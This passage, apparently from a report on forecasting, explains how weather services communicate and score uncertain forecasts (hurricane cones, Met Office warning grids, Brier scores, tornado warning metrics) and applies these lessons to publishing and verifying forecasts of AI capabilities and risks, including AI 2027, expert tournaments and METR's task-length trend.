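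For years the map also had a line down the middle, and in August 2004 it pointed towards Tampa as Hurricane Charley approached Florida. Charley turned early and struck near Punta Gorda, well to the south. The town had been inside the cone, but many residents had been watching the line. The centre now offers a version without the line, and in 2024 it began testing a map that also shows inland areas under hurricane warnings. This is closer to what residents want to know, which is what will happen where they live.

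### The British warning matrix

Britain's Met Office grades its weather warnings by how likely the weather is and how it would affect people. Forecasters place each warning on a grid with four levels of likelihood and four of impact, and its position determines whether the warning is yellow, amber or red. Red means that dangerous weather is very likely. Moderate snow can get a higher colour at rush hour than on a Sunday night because more people would be stuck in it.

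The colour of a Met Office weather warning combines likelihood and impact, so it loses some of the information in both. A yellow warning can mean that minor delays are almost certain, or that there is a small chance of floods that could kill people. The first calls for leaving home early, while the second might justify moving an elderly relative upstairs. People who see only the colour tend to read yellow as mild. The Met Office also publishes a grid that marks the warning's likelihood and impact, but a phone notification or headline may show only the colour.

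A regulator could use a similar grid for AI risks, since it would show at a glance why a 5% chance of a grave harm deserves attention. But the regulator should publish the probability beside the colour so that users can apply their own thresholds.

### Officials who want one answer

The most common objection to publishing probabilities is that officials want a single number, as they did in Grand Forks. A mayor has to build a dike to a specific height, and a minister has to decide whether to sign. Many officials don't have time to study a distribution, and the Swift Centre's director found that some ministers can't read a graph.

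Flood managers, however, do not all want forecasts in the same form. When the Weather Service's reviewers asked users along the Red River what they preferred, some wanted one best estimate and some wanted a range, in some cases only a narrow one. Some would have liked a range but said they would use only its highest value. Others wanted the chance of exceeding each of several levels. The reviewers found no common theme and recommended few immediate changes.

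A single number does not remove the uncertainty either. *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management* (Hoss, 2013) describes the daily forecasts that American emergency coordinators were still receiving 16 years after the Grand Forks flood. These gave one expected water level for each of the next four days. The error could be several feet, and the forecasts tended to be too low, especially at longer lead times. A coordinator who wants one number has to add her own margin, as Grand Forks did, without knowing how large it should be.

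There is less evidence on professionals than on the public because most of the experiments used students. Weather expertise doesn't guarantee that someone will read a probability correctly. A Dutch weather service official told Gigerenzer and colleagues that his institute found "striking" confusion when it asked people, including meteorologists, what its rain percentages meant. Some professionals work with probabilities every day, such as those at Sonoma Water who work on Lake Mendocino, though the Army Corps' manual for the lake uses a single figure.

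A trigger, an agreed probability above which people act, lets a forecasting service give a single answer and still publish the probability. The mayor can be told to "raise the dikes to 55 feet, because we agreed to protect against anything with more than a 10% chance", and anyone who wants to question that answer can see the probability. If the forecaster picks the single number instead, she also decides how much risk the city takes. *An ethical analysis of hydrometeorological prediction and decision* (Wahl, 2007) uses Grand Forks to examine this trade-off between the desire for certainty and the risk of missing an event.

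### *AI 2027* and its date

Readers of AI forecasts have mistaken an uncertain year for a firm one, as people in Grand Forks did with a flood height. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, and its title and month-by-month story suggested a firm date. The scenario reached a large audience, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, said that he had read it. Many readers took it as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027. The median estimate of its lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, was already 2028 when it was published, and some of his co-writers expected it later still.

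The title and the median can both fairly represent the forecast because forecasts of arrival dates are lopsided. An event can't arrive before today but may take decades, so the most likely single year usually comes before the median. The following figures are invented.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
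| 2028 | 14% | 42% |
| 2029 | 10% | 52% |
| 2030 or later, or never | 48% | |

The forecaster gives 2027 as the most likely year for the event and 2029 as the median, with a 28% chance that it happens by the end of 2027. A headline could fairly use either year, but a lab that plans to have safeguards ready by the end of 2027 would also need the 28% figure to know its risk of being too late.

The revisions caused more trouble than the original date. In June 2025 a detailed online critique argued that the group's forecast depended too heavily on the steep curve assumed in its model, and the modellers accepted some of its points. In November Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected the event around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Some news reports presented this as a failed or postponed prediction, and in January 2026 the group published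 a clarification of what it had forecast and when. By autumn 2026 its members' forecasts had moved earlier, to 2027.

Someone who followed only the headlines would have seen the date go from 2027 to 2030 and back, and might reasonably have stopped paying attention. The chance of arrival within a fixed period would have been a better guide to action. Suppose that bad news for AI developers cuts every probability in the table by a third. The median moves from 2029 into the 2030s, but the chance by the end of 2027 falls only from 28% to about 19%. A lab that acts when the chance reaches 5% should act in both cases. The group could also have put its range, "probably between 2026 and 2040", in the title, though fewer people would have read it.

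### "Cannot rule out"

AI companies' safety documents often describe uncertainty without numbers. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

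Both companies did act, so the phrase worked as a low-threshold trigger. But it gives readers little information as a forecast, because a lab could say it "can't rule out" a risk whether the chance was 1% or 60%. It could also use the same words for three models in a row while the risk rose tenfold. The repetition would then make the wording look routine, as happened with the repeated 49-foot figure. The phrase also leaves out which evidence is missing and when the lab expects to have it.

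A lab in the same position could publish something like this instead, with its own figures in place of these invented ones:

> We estimate a 20% chance that this model, without safeguards, can give a person with a biology degree serious help in making a biological weapon. Our six forecasters' estimates ranged from 8% to 35%, and our estimate for the previous model was 4%. We will conclude that the model can give such help if, in a trial ending on 30 September, at least twice as many people write a plan that outside experts judge workable when using the model as when using only a search engine. The 20% is not the chance of an attack or the share of users who would succeed. Our policy requires stronger safeguards above 5%, so we turned them on today. We will publish a new estimate on 1 July, or sooner if it passes 40%.

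The first paragraph gives the range that Grand Forks lacked, and the comparison with the previous model shows the trend. The second ties the forecast to a result that outsiders can check. The third makes clear what "20%" refers to, because readers could otherwise apply it to attacks, users or tasks, the kind of confusion that Gigerenzer and colleagues found. It also puts the action beside the probability, a combination that helped the student participants in Joslyn and LeClerc's research.

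Lawyers might object that the number could be used against the company after an accident. That risk is real and may explain some of the vagueness. But a regulator could remove much of the risk by asking every developer for the same figure in the same format, so that no company looks reckless for being the only one to state a probability.

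## Verification: how forecasts are scored and what scoring changes

If a lab publishes a percentage forecast for each of its models, outsiders can score the forecasts once there are enough of them. Weather services have scored their forecasts for decades. The arithmetic is easy, but deciding what to count is harder, and forecasters change what they do once they are scored.

### The Brier score

In 1950, Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed what is now the most widely used score for probability forecasts. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

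Suppose a forecaster makes 100 forecasts. In 20 of them she gives the event a 40% chance, and it happens eight times. In the other 80 she gives it a 2.5% chance, and it happens twice.

| Forecast | Outcome | Occasions | Squared difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Event | 8 | 0.36 | 2.88 |
| 40% | No event | 12 | 0.16 | 1.92 |
| 2.5% | Event | 2 | 0.9506 | 1.90 |
| 2.5% | No event | 78 | 0.0006 | 0.05 |

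The total is 6.75, so her Brier score is 0.0675. The event happened 10 times in 100, so forecasting 10% every time would have scored 0.09. Her skill is 1 − 0.0675/0.09, or 0.25, which means her score was a quarter lower than the score from always forecasting the base rate.

Allan Murphy later showed that the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Reliability* is the gap between each stated probability and how often the event then happened, squared and averaged over all the forecasts, so lower is better despite the name. It is zero here because the event followed 40% of her 40% forecasts and 2.5% of her 2.5% forecasts. *Resolution* measures how far her forecasts separated risky occasions from safe ones. The event happened 30 percentage points more often than the base rate after her 40% forecasts and 7.5 points less often after her 2.5% forecasts,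 so resolution is (20 × 0.3² + 80 × 0.075²)/100, or 0.0225. *Uncertainty* is the base rate times one minus the base rate, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and depends only on the events. Her score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0 − 0.0225 + 0.09 = 0.0675.

A poor score can come from poor reliability or poor resolution, and only the first is easy to repair. Suppose a colleague picks out the same 20 risky occasions but says 80% each time instead of 40%. Her reliability term rises to 0.032 and her score to 0.0995, which is worse than always forecasting the base rate. A user who has seen her record can read her 80% as 40% and recover all of the skill. No such correction can help a forecaster who says 10% every time, because her forecasts don't distinguish risky occasions from safe ones.

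The Brier score, where lower is better, also gives forecasters a reason to publish what they believe. If a forecaster thinks the chance of a flood is 30%, her expected score is 0.21 if she publishes 30% and 0.25 if she publishes 10%. Any forecast other than 30% gives her a worse expected score. This incentive works only if she cares more about her score than about whether her forecast alarms people.

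Some serious mistakes in forecasting very rare events barely change the Brier score. If an event happens on ten of 1,000 occasions, a forecaster who says 1% every time scores 0.0099, and one who says 0.1% scores about 0.0100. The scores differ by less than 1%, yet a lab with a cost-loss ratio of 0.5% should take precautions under the first forecast but not the second.

### Hits, false alarms and Finley's tornadoes

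Many warnings are a yes or no, and scorers sort them into a two-by-two table. *NWS Tornado Warnings*, by Kennedy, Brooks and Correia, traces the table's use for tornadoes to John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army's Signal Corps who forecast in the spring of 1884 whether each district would have a tornado.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
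| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time, but critics soon pointed out that he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had never forecast a tornado. Percent correct is misleading for rare events because nearly all the credit comes from correctly forecasting that nothing will happen, as Finley did in 2,680 cases.

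Two other measures leave those cases out. The *hit rate* is the share of events that had a warning, here 28 of 51, or 55%. The *false-alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that no event followed, here 72 of 100. Forecasters can easily improve either one at the expense of the other, for example by warning all the time to get a perfect hit rate or never warning to avoid false alarms. Western University's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment*, which scores Canada's warnings, therefore adds the *critical success index*. This is the number of warned tornadoes divided by the number of cases with a warning, a tornado or both. Finley's is 28 out of 123, or 0.23.

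The false-alarm ratio is easy to confuse with the share of quiet occasions on which people get a warning. For Finley's forecasts, that share was only 72 of 2,752, or 2.6%. The shop owner in the earlier flood example received a warning in 5% of dry years, but three in four of her warnings were false. Both of her figures are correct, so a defender of the service could quote the first and a critic the second.

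### Scoring on a schedule

ECMWF tracks a few headline scores from year to year. The score for its ensemble is the number of days ahead that forecasts of temperature about 1.5 kilometres up, in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, keep a skill of at least 0.25 over the usual weather for the season. The underlying score in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible temperature threshold, so 0.25 means much the same as in the worked example. A government that pays for ECMWF's computers can understand "half a day further ahead" more easily than a fall in a squared error. An AI forecaster could report how many months ahead her forecasts of a benchmark still beat a simple extension of the trend.

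The US National Hurricane Center scores its own forecasts every year. Its forecasters predict each storm's position and strongest wind every six hours, for up to five days ahead. After the season, staff reconstruct each storm's path and strength and measure how far off the forecasts were. The *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025 and compares them with the errors of simple models that use only a storm's current behaviour and the behaviour of past storms.

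| 2025 season | Atlantic | Eastern North Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 240 | 298 |
| Average position error, 12 hours ahead | 37 km | 35 km |
| Average position error, 5 days ahead | 300 km | 185 km |
| Position error against the 2020–24 average | Up to 14% lower | 15–30% lower |
| Simple model's position error against its 2020–24 average | From 8% lower to 4% higher | 5–15% lower at most lead times |
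| Wind error against the 2020–24 average | 40–50% higher from 60 hours ahead | 20–30% lower from 48 hours ahead |
| Simple model's wind error against its 2020–24 average | Up to 90% higher | Lower at most lead times |

In 2025, the Atlantic forecasters missed the storm's position two days ahead by 99 kilometres on average. Their skill was 72%, which implies that the simple model missed by about 350 kilometres. The center reports to Congress on two-day goals of 96 kilometres for position and 10 knots for wind, and it missed both, the second by 3.7 knots. The skill of the wind forecasts still stayed near its record, because the simple model also did far worse than usual in a season when an unusual share of the storms strengthened very fast. An official who saw only the goals might conclude that wind forecasts were getting worse. In the eastern Pacific, the forecasters set records for accuracy,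 but the season was also easier than normal to forecast. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) found that Atlantic position forecasts had set records at every lead time the year before.

Some people have argued that the center should use an average of several computer models as the reference, which would be harder to beat. The center kept the simple model because its errors track the difficulty of a season reasonably well, though they are a poor guide to the difficulty of a single storm. The simple model's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variation in the official position errors one day ahead, but only 23% five days ahead.

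Scoring can also show that a forecast did worse than the reference. Colorado State University scores its own forecasts for the whole Atlantic hurricane season. Its first forecast for 2025 put an index of overall activity at 165. The actual value was 141, much closer to the long-run average of 135. The university's forecasts of storm energy in the western part of the ocean clearly beat the average. One season isn't enough to tell whether the forecasts have skill.

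In 2025, the first season in which the center's forecasters used AI models in their daily work, Google DeepMind's model slightly beat them on storm position up to three days ahead in the Atlantic, and beat them from two to five days ahead in the eastern Pacific. Cangialosi and colleagues compare forecasts only on the same set of cases, because a model that skipped the hard storms would otherwise look better than it was. The DeepMind model became available late, so they left out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones.

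The center's forecasters also issue probabilities that they set by judgment, which makes them resemble AI forecasts. Every six hours they give the chance, in steps of 10%, that each area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone within two days and within seven. Over 664 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, the two-day probabilities were well calibrated, although storms formed slightly more often than the forecasts of 70 to 90% implied. The seven-day forecasts of 10 to 30% were too low. Cangialosi and colleagues combined three seasons and found that the seven-day forecasts were too low at most levels. A port manager who knows this can raise the seven-day probabilities a little.

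The National Hurricane Center uses its past forecast errors to set the size of the hurricane cone. According to its *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, the cone encloses a circle around each forecast position, sized from the official forecast errors of the past five years. The center updates the sizes every year, and it made the 2026 Atlantic cone 4 to 8% smaller than the 2025 one. Because the size is based on past seasons, an erratic storm gets the same cone as a steady one, as PreventionWeb explains. In 2026 the center is testing a cone made of ellipses, which treats errors in a storm's forecast speed separately from errors in its forecast direction.

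An AI forecasting group with five years of dated forecasts could set its ranges in the same way, using how many months off its past forecasts had usually been. The ranges would be reliable only if future errors resembled past ones, which is a less safe assumption for AI than for hurricanes because the methods behind AI progress change and the physics of hurricanes does not.

### Tornado warnings after 2011

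Forecasters who issue yes-or-no warnings can cut their false alarms by warning less often, and US tornado forecasters seem to have done so. Being more cautious doesn't help a hurricane forecaster improve a position forecast.

Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, examined warnings from 1986 to 2016. They counted a tornado as detected only if the warning came before it touched down. Until 2007, the Weather Service also counted warnings issued while the tornado was on the ground. Under that definition, they point out, an office that warned of every tornado only once it was on the ground would have had a perfect hit rate.

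The share of tornadoes with advance warning rose from 26% in 1986 to 70% in 2011, then dropped to about 50% in 2013–16. When there was advance warning, it came 18.8 minutes ahead on average up to 2011 and 15.6 minutes ahead afterwards. The false-alarm ratio also fell. Forecasters had begun to issue most warnings for about 30 minutes instead of 45, which contributed to the drop in advance warnings and the shorter notice.

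Brooks and Correia separate a forecaster's skill from her threshold. Storms that produce tornadoes tend to show stronger evidence on radar than storms that don't, but the two groups overlap. Skill is how well the available science separates them, and the threshold is how much evidence a forecaster wants before she warns. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed tornadoes, even if skill stays the same. When Brooks and Correia plotted each year's hit rate against its false alarms, the years after 2011 lay on the same skill curve as the years just before, but at a higher threshold.

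They link the change to the tornadoes of spring 2011, especially the one that killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, after which reviewers called for fewer false alarms. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. The mix of weak and strong tornadoes barely changed and explains less than a tenth of the drop. Warnings for severe thunderstorms, which had not come under the same pressure, changed little or not at all in 2012.

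In 2008–11, forecasters warned of about 66 of every 100 tornadoes in advance, with a false-alarm ratio of around 75%. Assuming one warning per detected tornado, they also issued about 198 false alarms. In 2012–16 they caught about 53 of every 100. Brooks and Correia estimate that detection falls about twice as fast as the false-alarm ratio, which would put the new ratio near 69% and the false alarms near 118. For every 100 tornadoes, then, there were roughly 80 fewer false alarms, but 13 more tornadoes arrived without advance warning. The change was worthwhile only if six false alarms do more harm than losing the advance warning of one tornado, and Brooks and Correia knew of no estimates of these harms. Most of the drop in detection came from weak tornadoes, which strengthens the case for the change, but the warning threshold seems to have moved before anyone had worked out where it should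 be.

Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) found in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* that the pattern persisted through fiscal year 2022. In the 12 years from 2011, the Weather Service met its false-alarm goal nine times and never met its goals for detection or lead time. The current goals are a false-alarm ratio of at most 71%, a detection rate of at least 72% and a lead time of at least 13 minutes. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they repeat Brooks and Correia's explanation.

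They also found a mistake in how the Weather Service described its score. The public definition of lead time is the time between the warning and the tornado. Since fiscal year 2008, however, the agency has calculated it for each minute that a tornado is on the ground and averaged the results. In December 2022, a tornado near Dallas touched down seven minutes before the warning and stayed on the ground for nine minutes after it. People in its path at the start had no notice, but the official lead time was 2.65 minutes. From 2017 to 2022, this method made the average lead time 12%, or 0.85 minutes, longer than it would have been under the public definition.

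The same average hides good performance on the strongest tornadoes. Those rated 3 or higher on the 0-to-5 damage scale are about 3% of the total but cause most tornado deaths, and the Weather Service has met its lead-time goal for them since 2008. Schoor, Gibbs and Camp, who work for the agency, argue in *Reevaluating Performance in the Statistical Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* that its scoring methods have not kept up with improvements in the warnings.

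A company could easily repeat the mistake with AI. If its board counts the times the security chief bought equipment that turned out to be unnecessary, but nobody counts the times a dangerous model arrived before the equipment did, she will learn to wait for more evidence. The English flood officers were in a similar position when they feared a bad score for a warning without a flood. Brooks and Correia advise setting goals for missed events and false alarms together.

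### Hindcasts and events too rare to score

Hindcasts, which rerun today's model over past years, give a service hundreds of scored cases at once, including extremes that may not recur for decades. But they can easily make a model look better than it is. The hurricane center's simple model makes substantially smaller errors when staff feed it storm positions corrected after the season than when they feed it the estimates available on the day, so the center uses the same-day estimates for its yearly skill scores. Researchers can also tune a method to the years on which they test it, as probably happened with Lake Mendocino's risk curve. A machine-learning model needs to be tested on years left out of its training. This is difficult for AI systems that forecast world events, since the text they learned from may include the outcomes.

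Some events are still too rare to score year by year. Brooks and Correia left the two strongest classes of tornado off their charts of yearly performance because there were so few. When Bewley and colleagues recommended scoring the Weather Service on lives lost, its parent agency replied that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone, and half of those kill one person. The agency agreed only in part with the recommendation and offered to test a measure such as deaths per tornado.

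To score forecasts of rare events, services usually combine several years of results, as the hurricane center does, and score a similar but more common event. The second method assumes that forecasters do about as well on the rare event as on the common one, but weather forecasters have done better on some rare events and worse on others. For many years after 2000, they warned in advance of about 90% of tornadoes rated 3, against 60 to 70% of the weakest, so a score based on all tornadoes understates their performance on strong ones. An average score for all hurricanes overstates their performance on the few that strengthen very fast, which are harder to predict.

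Checking a small probability takes many forecasts. Suppose forecasters say 1% about 100 unrelated events and none happens. The chance of that result is 37% if the true probability is 1%, and 90% if it is 0.1%. They would need about 300 forecasts without an event before 1% looked clearly too high. After a single disaster, services write a detailed review, as the Weather Service did after Grand Forks. Reviewers can find a mistake such as the faulty conversion from flow to height, but they can't tell from one event whether the stated odds were right.

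### The minimum routine

A verification routine needs at least five things. The right-hand column applies them to the security chief's earlier question of whether the lab will have trained a model that passes its hacking test by the start of 2028.

| Part | In the weather services | For the security chief |
|---|---|---|
| A question fixed beforehand | Whether a warning counts if it comes after touchdown | The test, the testing date and the pass mark, all in writing |
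| A reference forecast | A simple model of storm motion | The chance that follows from extending past test scores |
| An archive | The National Hurricane Center publishes its Atlantic forecast errors back to 1970 | Every percentage, saved on the day of issue |
| A named scorer | Western University, for Canada's tornado warnings | An outside tester who doesn't write the forecasts |
| A rule for withdrawal | Written policies on ending a product | Stop if the forecasts do worse than the reference |

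The archive has to keep the original number. When a storm changes suddenly, the hurricane center issues a special update, but it still scores the forecast that the update replaced. Otherwise a forecaster could improve her record by revising at the last moment.

An outside scorer isn't essential, since the hurricane center is frank about its misses in its own reports. But the center scores its forecasts against storm paths it reconstructs itself, whereas the Met Office's *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025* uses storm positions from other centres. Outsiders are also more likely to notice a wrong definition. The Weather Service had published its lead times under the wrong one for well over a decade when Bewley and colleagues pointed it out.

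Services are weakest at withdrawing tools and forecasts that perform badly. Bewley and colleagues list ten tornado research projects that the Weather Service had brought into use since 2020 without measuring whether they improved its warnings. The agency's policies on verification and on ending products do not cover checking such projects, so a tool that makes warnings worse could stay in use indefinitely. Some epidemic forecasters, however, have withdrawn forecasts that scored badly.

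If the forecasters answered only the security chief's one question each quarter, she would have 12 overlapping forecasts after three years, too few for any such rule. If they also answered nine related questions each time, for example about easier hacking tests, she would have 120. The lab could then have a rule that it stops using the forecasters' percentages and goes back to the trend if their Brier score over those 120 forecasts is worse than the reference's. It would have been calculating the trend all along.

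## The track record of AI forecasts

People have begun to score past predictions of what AI would be able to do by a given date. Most of the scored forecasts underestimated AI's abilities or expected them too late, but some of the best-known predictions by company leaders gave dates that were too early. Nobody yet has a record long enough to base a forecast's range on past errors, as hurricane forecasters do.

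### The 2022 tournament

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions, of which 38 had come due by mid-2025. Four of those 38 concerned AI tests. Three were about MATH, a set of competition problems for school pupils, MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long passages. The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened.

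| Result | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a 3-in-100,000 chance of all four happening. But the same advances in language models drove all four, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

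The experts' olympiad forecast has a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' has 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score. Both scores are very poor, but the two forecasts could have had very different value to a decision maker. A security chief who prepares for a threat once its probability reaches 5% would have acted on the experts' forecast of 8.6% but not on the superforecasters' 2.3%.

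The forecasters expected much more progress on climate technology than there was, so they did not underestimate technology in general. In 2024, machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Correcting all the tournament's forecasts towards faster progress would have made these less accurate.

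Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The typical individual did no better than two simple methods, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the group's answers was much more accurate than the typical individual, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks. A minister therefore can't use these scores to decide whose estimate of the risk of human extinction to believe.

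### Forecasts for 2025

Early in 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most had heard about the survey through the site's newsletter or social media, and half expected AI to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

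| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software | 55%, soon 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
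| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though some were too high and others too low. The largest error was on hacking, where some respondents had expected labs to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. Revenue was nearly twice the forecast, and the public worried about technology much less than respondents expected. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had better data for extrapolating test scores than for extrapolating AI's effects in the world.

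These respondents were unusually confident of fast progress, so a year of fast progress favored their forecasts. But within the group, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored no better than those who expected it later. Their accuracy on benchmarks may be due more to the short lead time and the published scores than to their general view of AI.

### Forecasts of dangerous abilities

Respondents to the same survey estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of four risks during 2025. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised its rating for all of these three. The Brier score over the three questions is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are very few. Many respondents doubted that a model could give non-experts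 meaningful help with such weapons, which explains much of the low forecast for that risk.

Nobody could score the fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025. If a government bases a trigger on a lab's own risk rating, the lab could likewise make the trigger unusable by changing the scale.

Timing forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk were further off. Most of the participating biology and biosecurity experts expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. Tests by the biosecurity group SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3 model did so in the spring of 2025.

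The error matters because the experts also forecast that the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% once AI could match the virologists. A health minister who relied on their dates would have planned for the higher risk some time in the 2030s, although AI had already matched the virologists before the study came out. The forecasters could have avoided this by testing current models before asking when one would pass.

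### Mathematics in 2026

Few questions put to LEAP, the institute's monthly panel, have reached their deadlines, but AI has already exceeded several of the panel's forecasts. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, scored his own answers and compared them with other members'. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, also well above the panel's average, and AI reached 53% a year early. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

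The AI Digest's respondents, asked months earlier, had been almost exactly right about FrontierMath at the end of 2025. The difference suggests that the panel could have done much better with the information it had. Todd blames his own low forecasts on two mistakes. He assumed a pace halfway between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the older, slower one. He also read the scores on the wrong scale. When a low score is growing at a steady percentage rate, going from 10% to 20% takes about as long as going from 2% to 4%, so a test on which AI has just reached 10% may be close to its steepest gains.

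Forecasters did worst on famous open problems, such as the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of that kind, and their median answer was about 2054. LEAP's experts were less far off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, which is about 4% a year if spread evenly over the 15 years. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters put the chance for that year at only 5%.

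In September 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20, so this result alone would not show that the forecast was wrong. But the forecasts for the olympiad, FrontierMath and the virology test had also underestimated AI.

The exact wording of such a question determines when it resolves. Todd says formal validation of the Navier–Stokes proof could take several years, so a trigger tied to the award of the prize could be met long after AI became able to produce such a proof.

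### Forecasts that came too early

Company leaders' forecasts have more often been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had been settled by September. Only the prediction of an olympiad gold medal in 2025 came true. The four misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate exaggerates how often people in general are too early. Todd finds that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months, since what they expected within six months mostly happened within six to 18 months.

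*AI 2027* included many numbers that could be checked later, although readers often took it as a firm date. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so that a year of the story took about 18 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but the method they chose gave a lower result than the obvious alternative, whose median was 84%. By July they had raised their estimate to about 75%. The scenario was too slow on at least one measure, as it had the leading AI company earning 38 billion dollars a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about 65 billion.

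Kokotajlo had published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found that its technical claims mostly held up, including the prediction that chatbots would turn into models that write notes to themselves and then into agents. Most of its claims about politics and culture did not hold up. This is a problem for policy triggers. Nardo expects politics and the economy to matter more and more to how AI develops, and people can't forecast them by extending a line on a graph.

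### METR's trend as a forecast

METR's time-horizon series can be extended to forecast AI progress, although METR did not issue it as a forecast. In March 2025 METR estimated that the length of task that AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress has been faster since then. In 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened the doubling time its members had been using from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months, partly because METR's revised series showed a steeper trend.

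Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference to a forecast. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks today. In 18 months it will do tasks of about six hours if the length doubles every seven months, ten hours if it doubles every 5.5 months, and 23 hours if it doubles every four. Forecasts based on the long-run trend were right that task length would grow but underestimated how fast. Forecasters who used judgment also underestimated the speed. Most expected the task length at an 80% success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

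AI has performed much better on METR's benchmark than in real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's series with figures OpenAI and Google have published on work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length is 33 times what OpenAI measured and 41 times what Google measured. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high compared with either company's figure. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if task length doubles every four months, work inside OpenAI is about 20 months behind the extrapolated benchmark. Naam adds that the gap grew between June and October.

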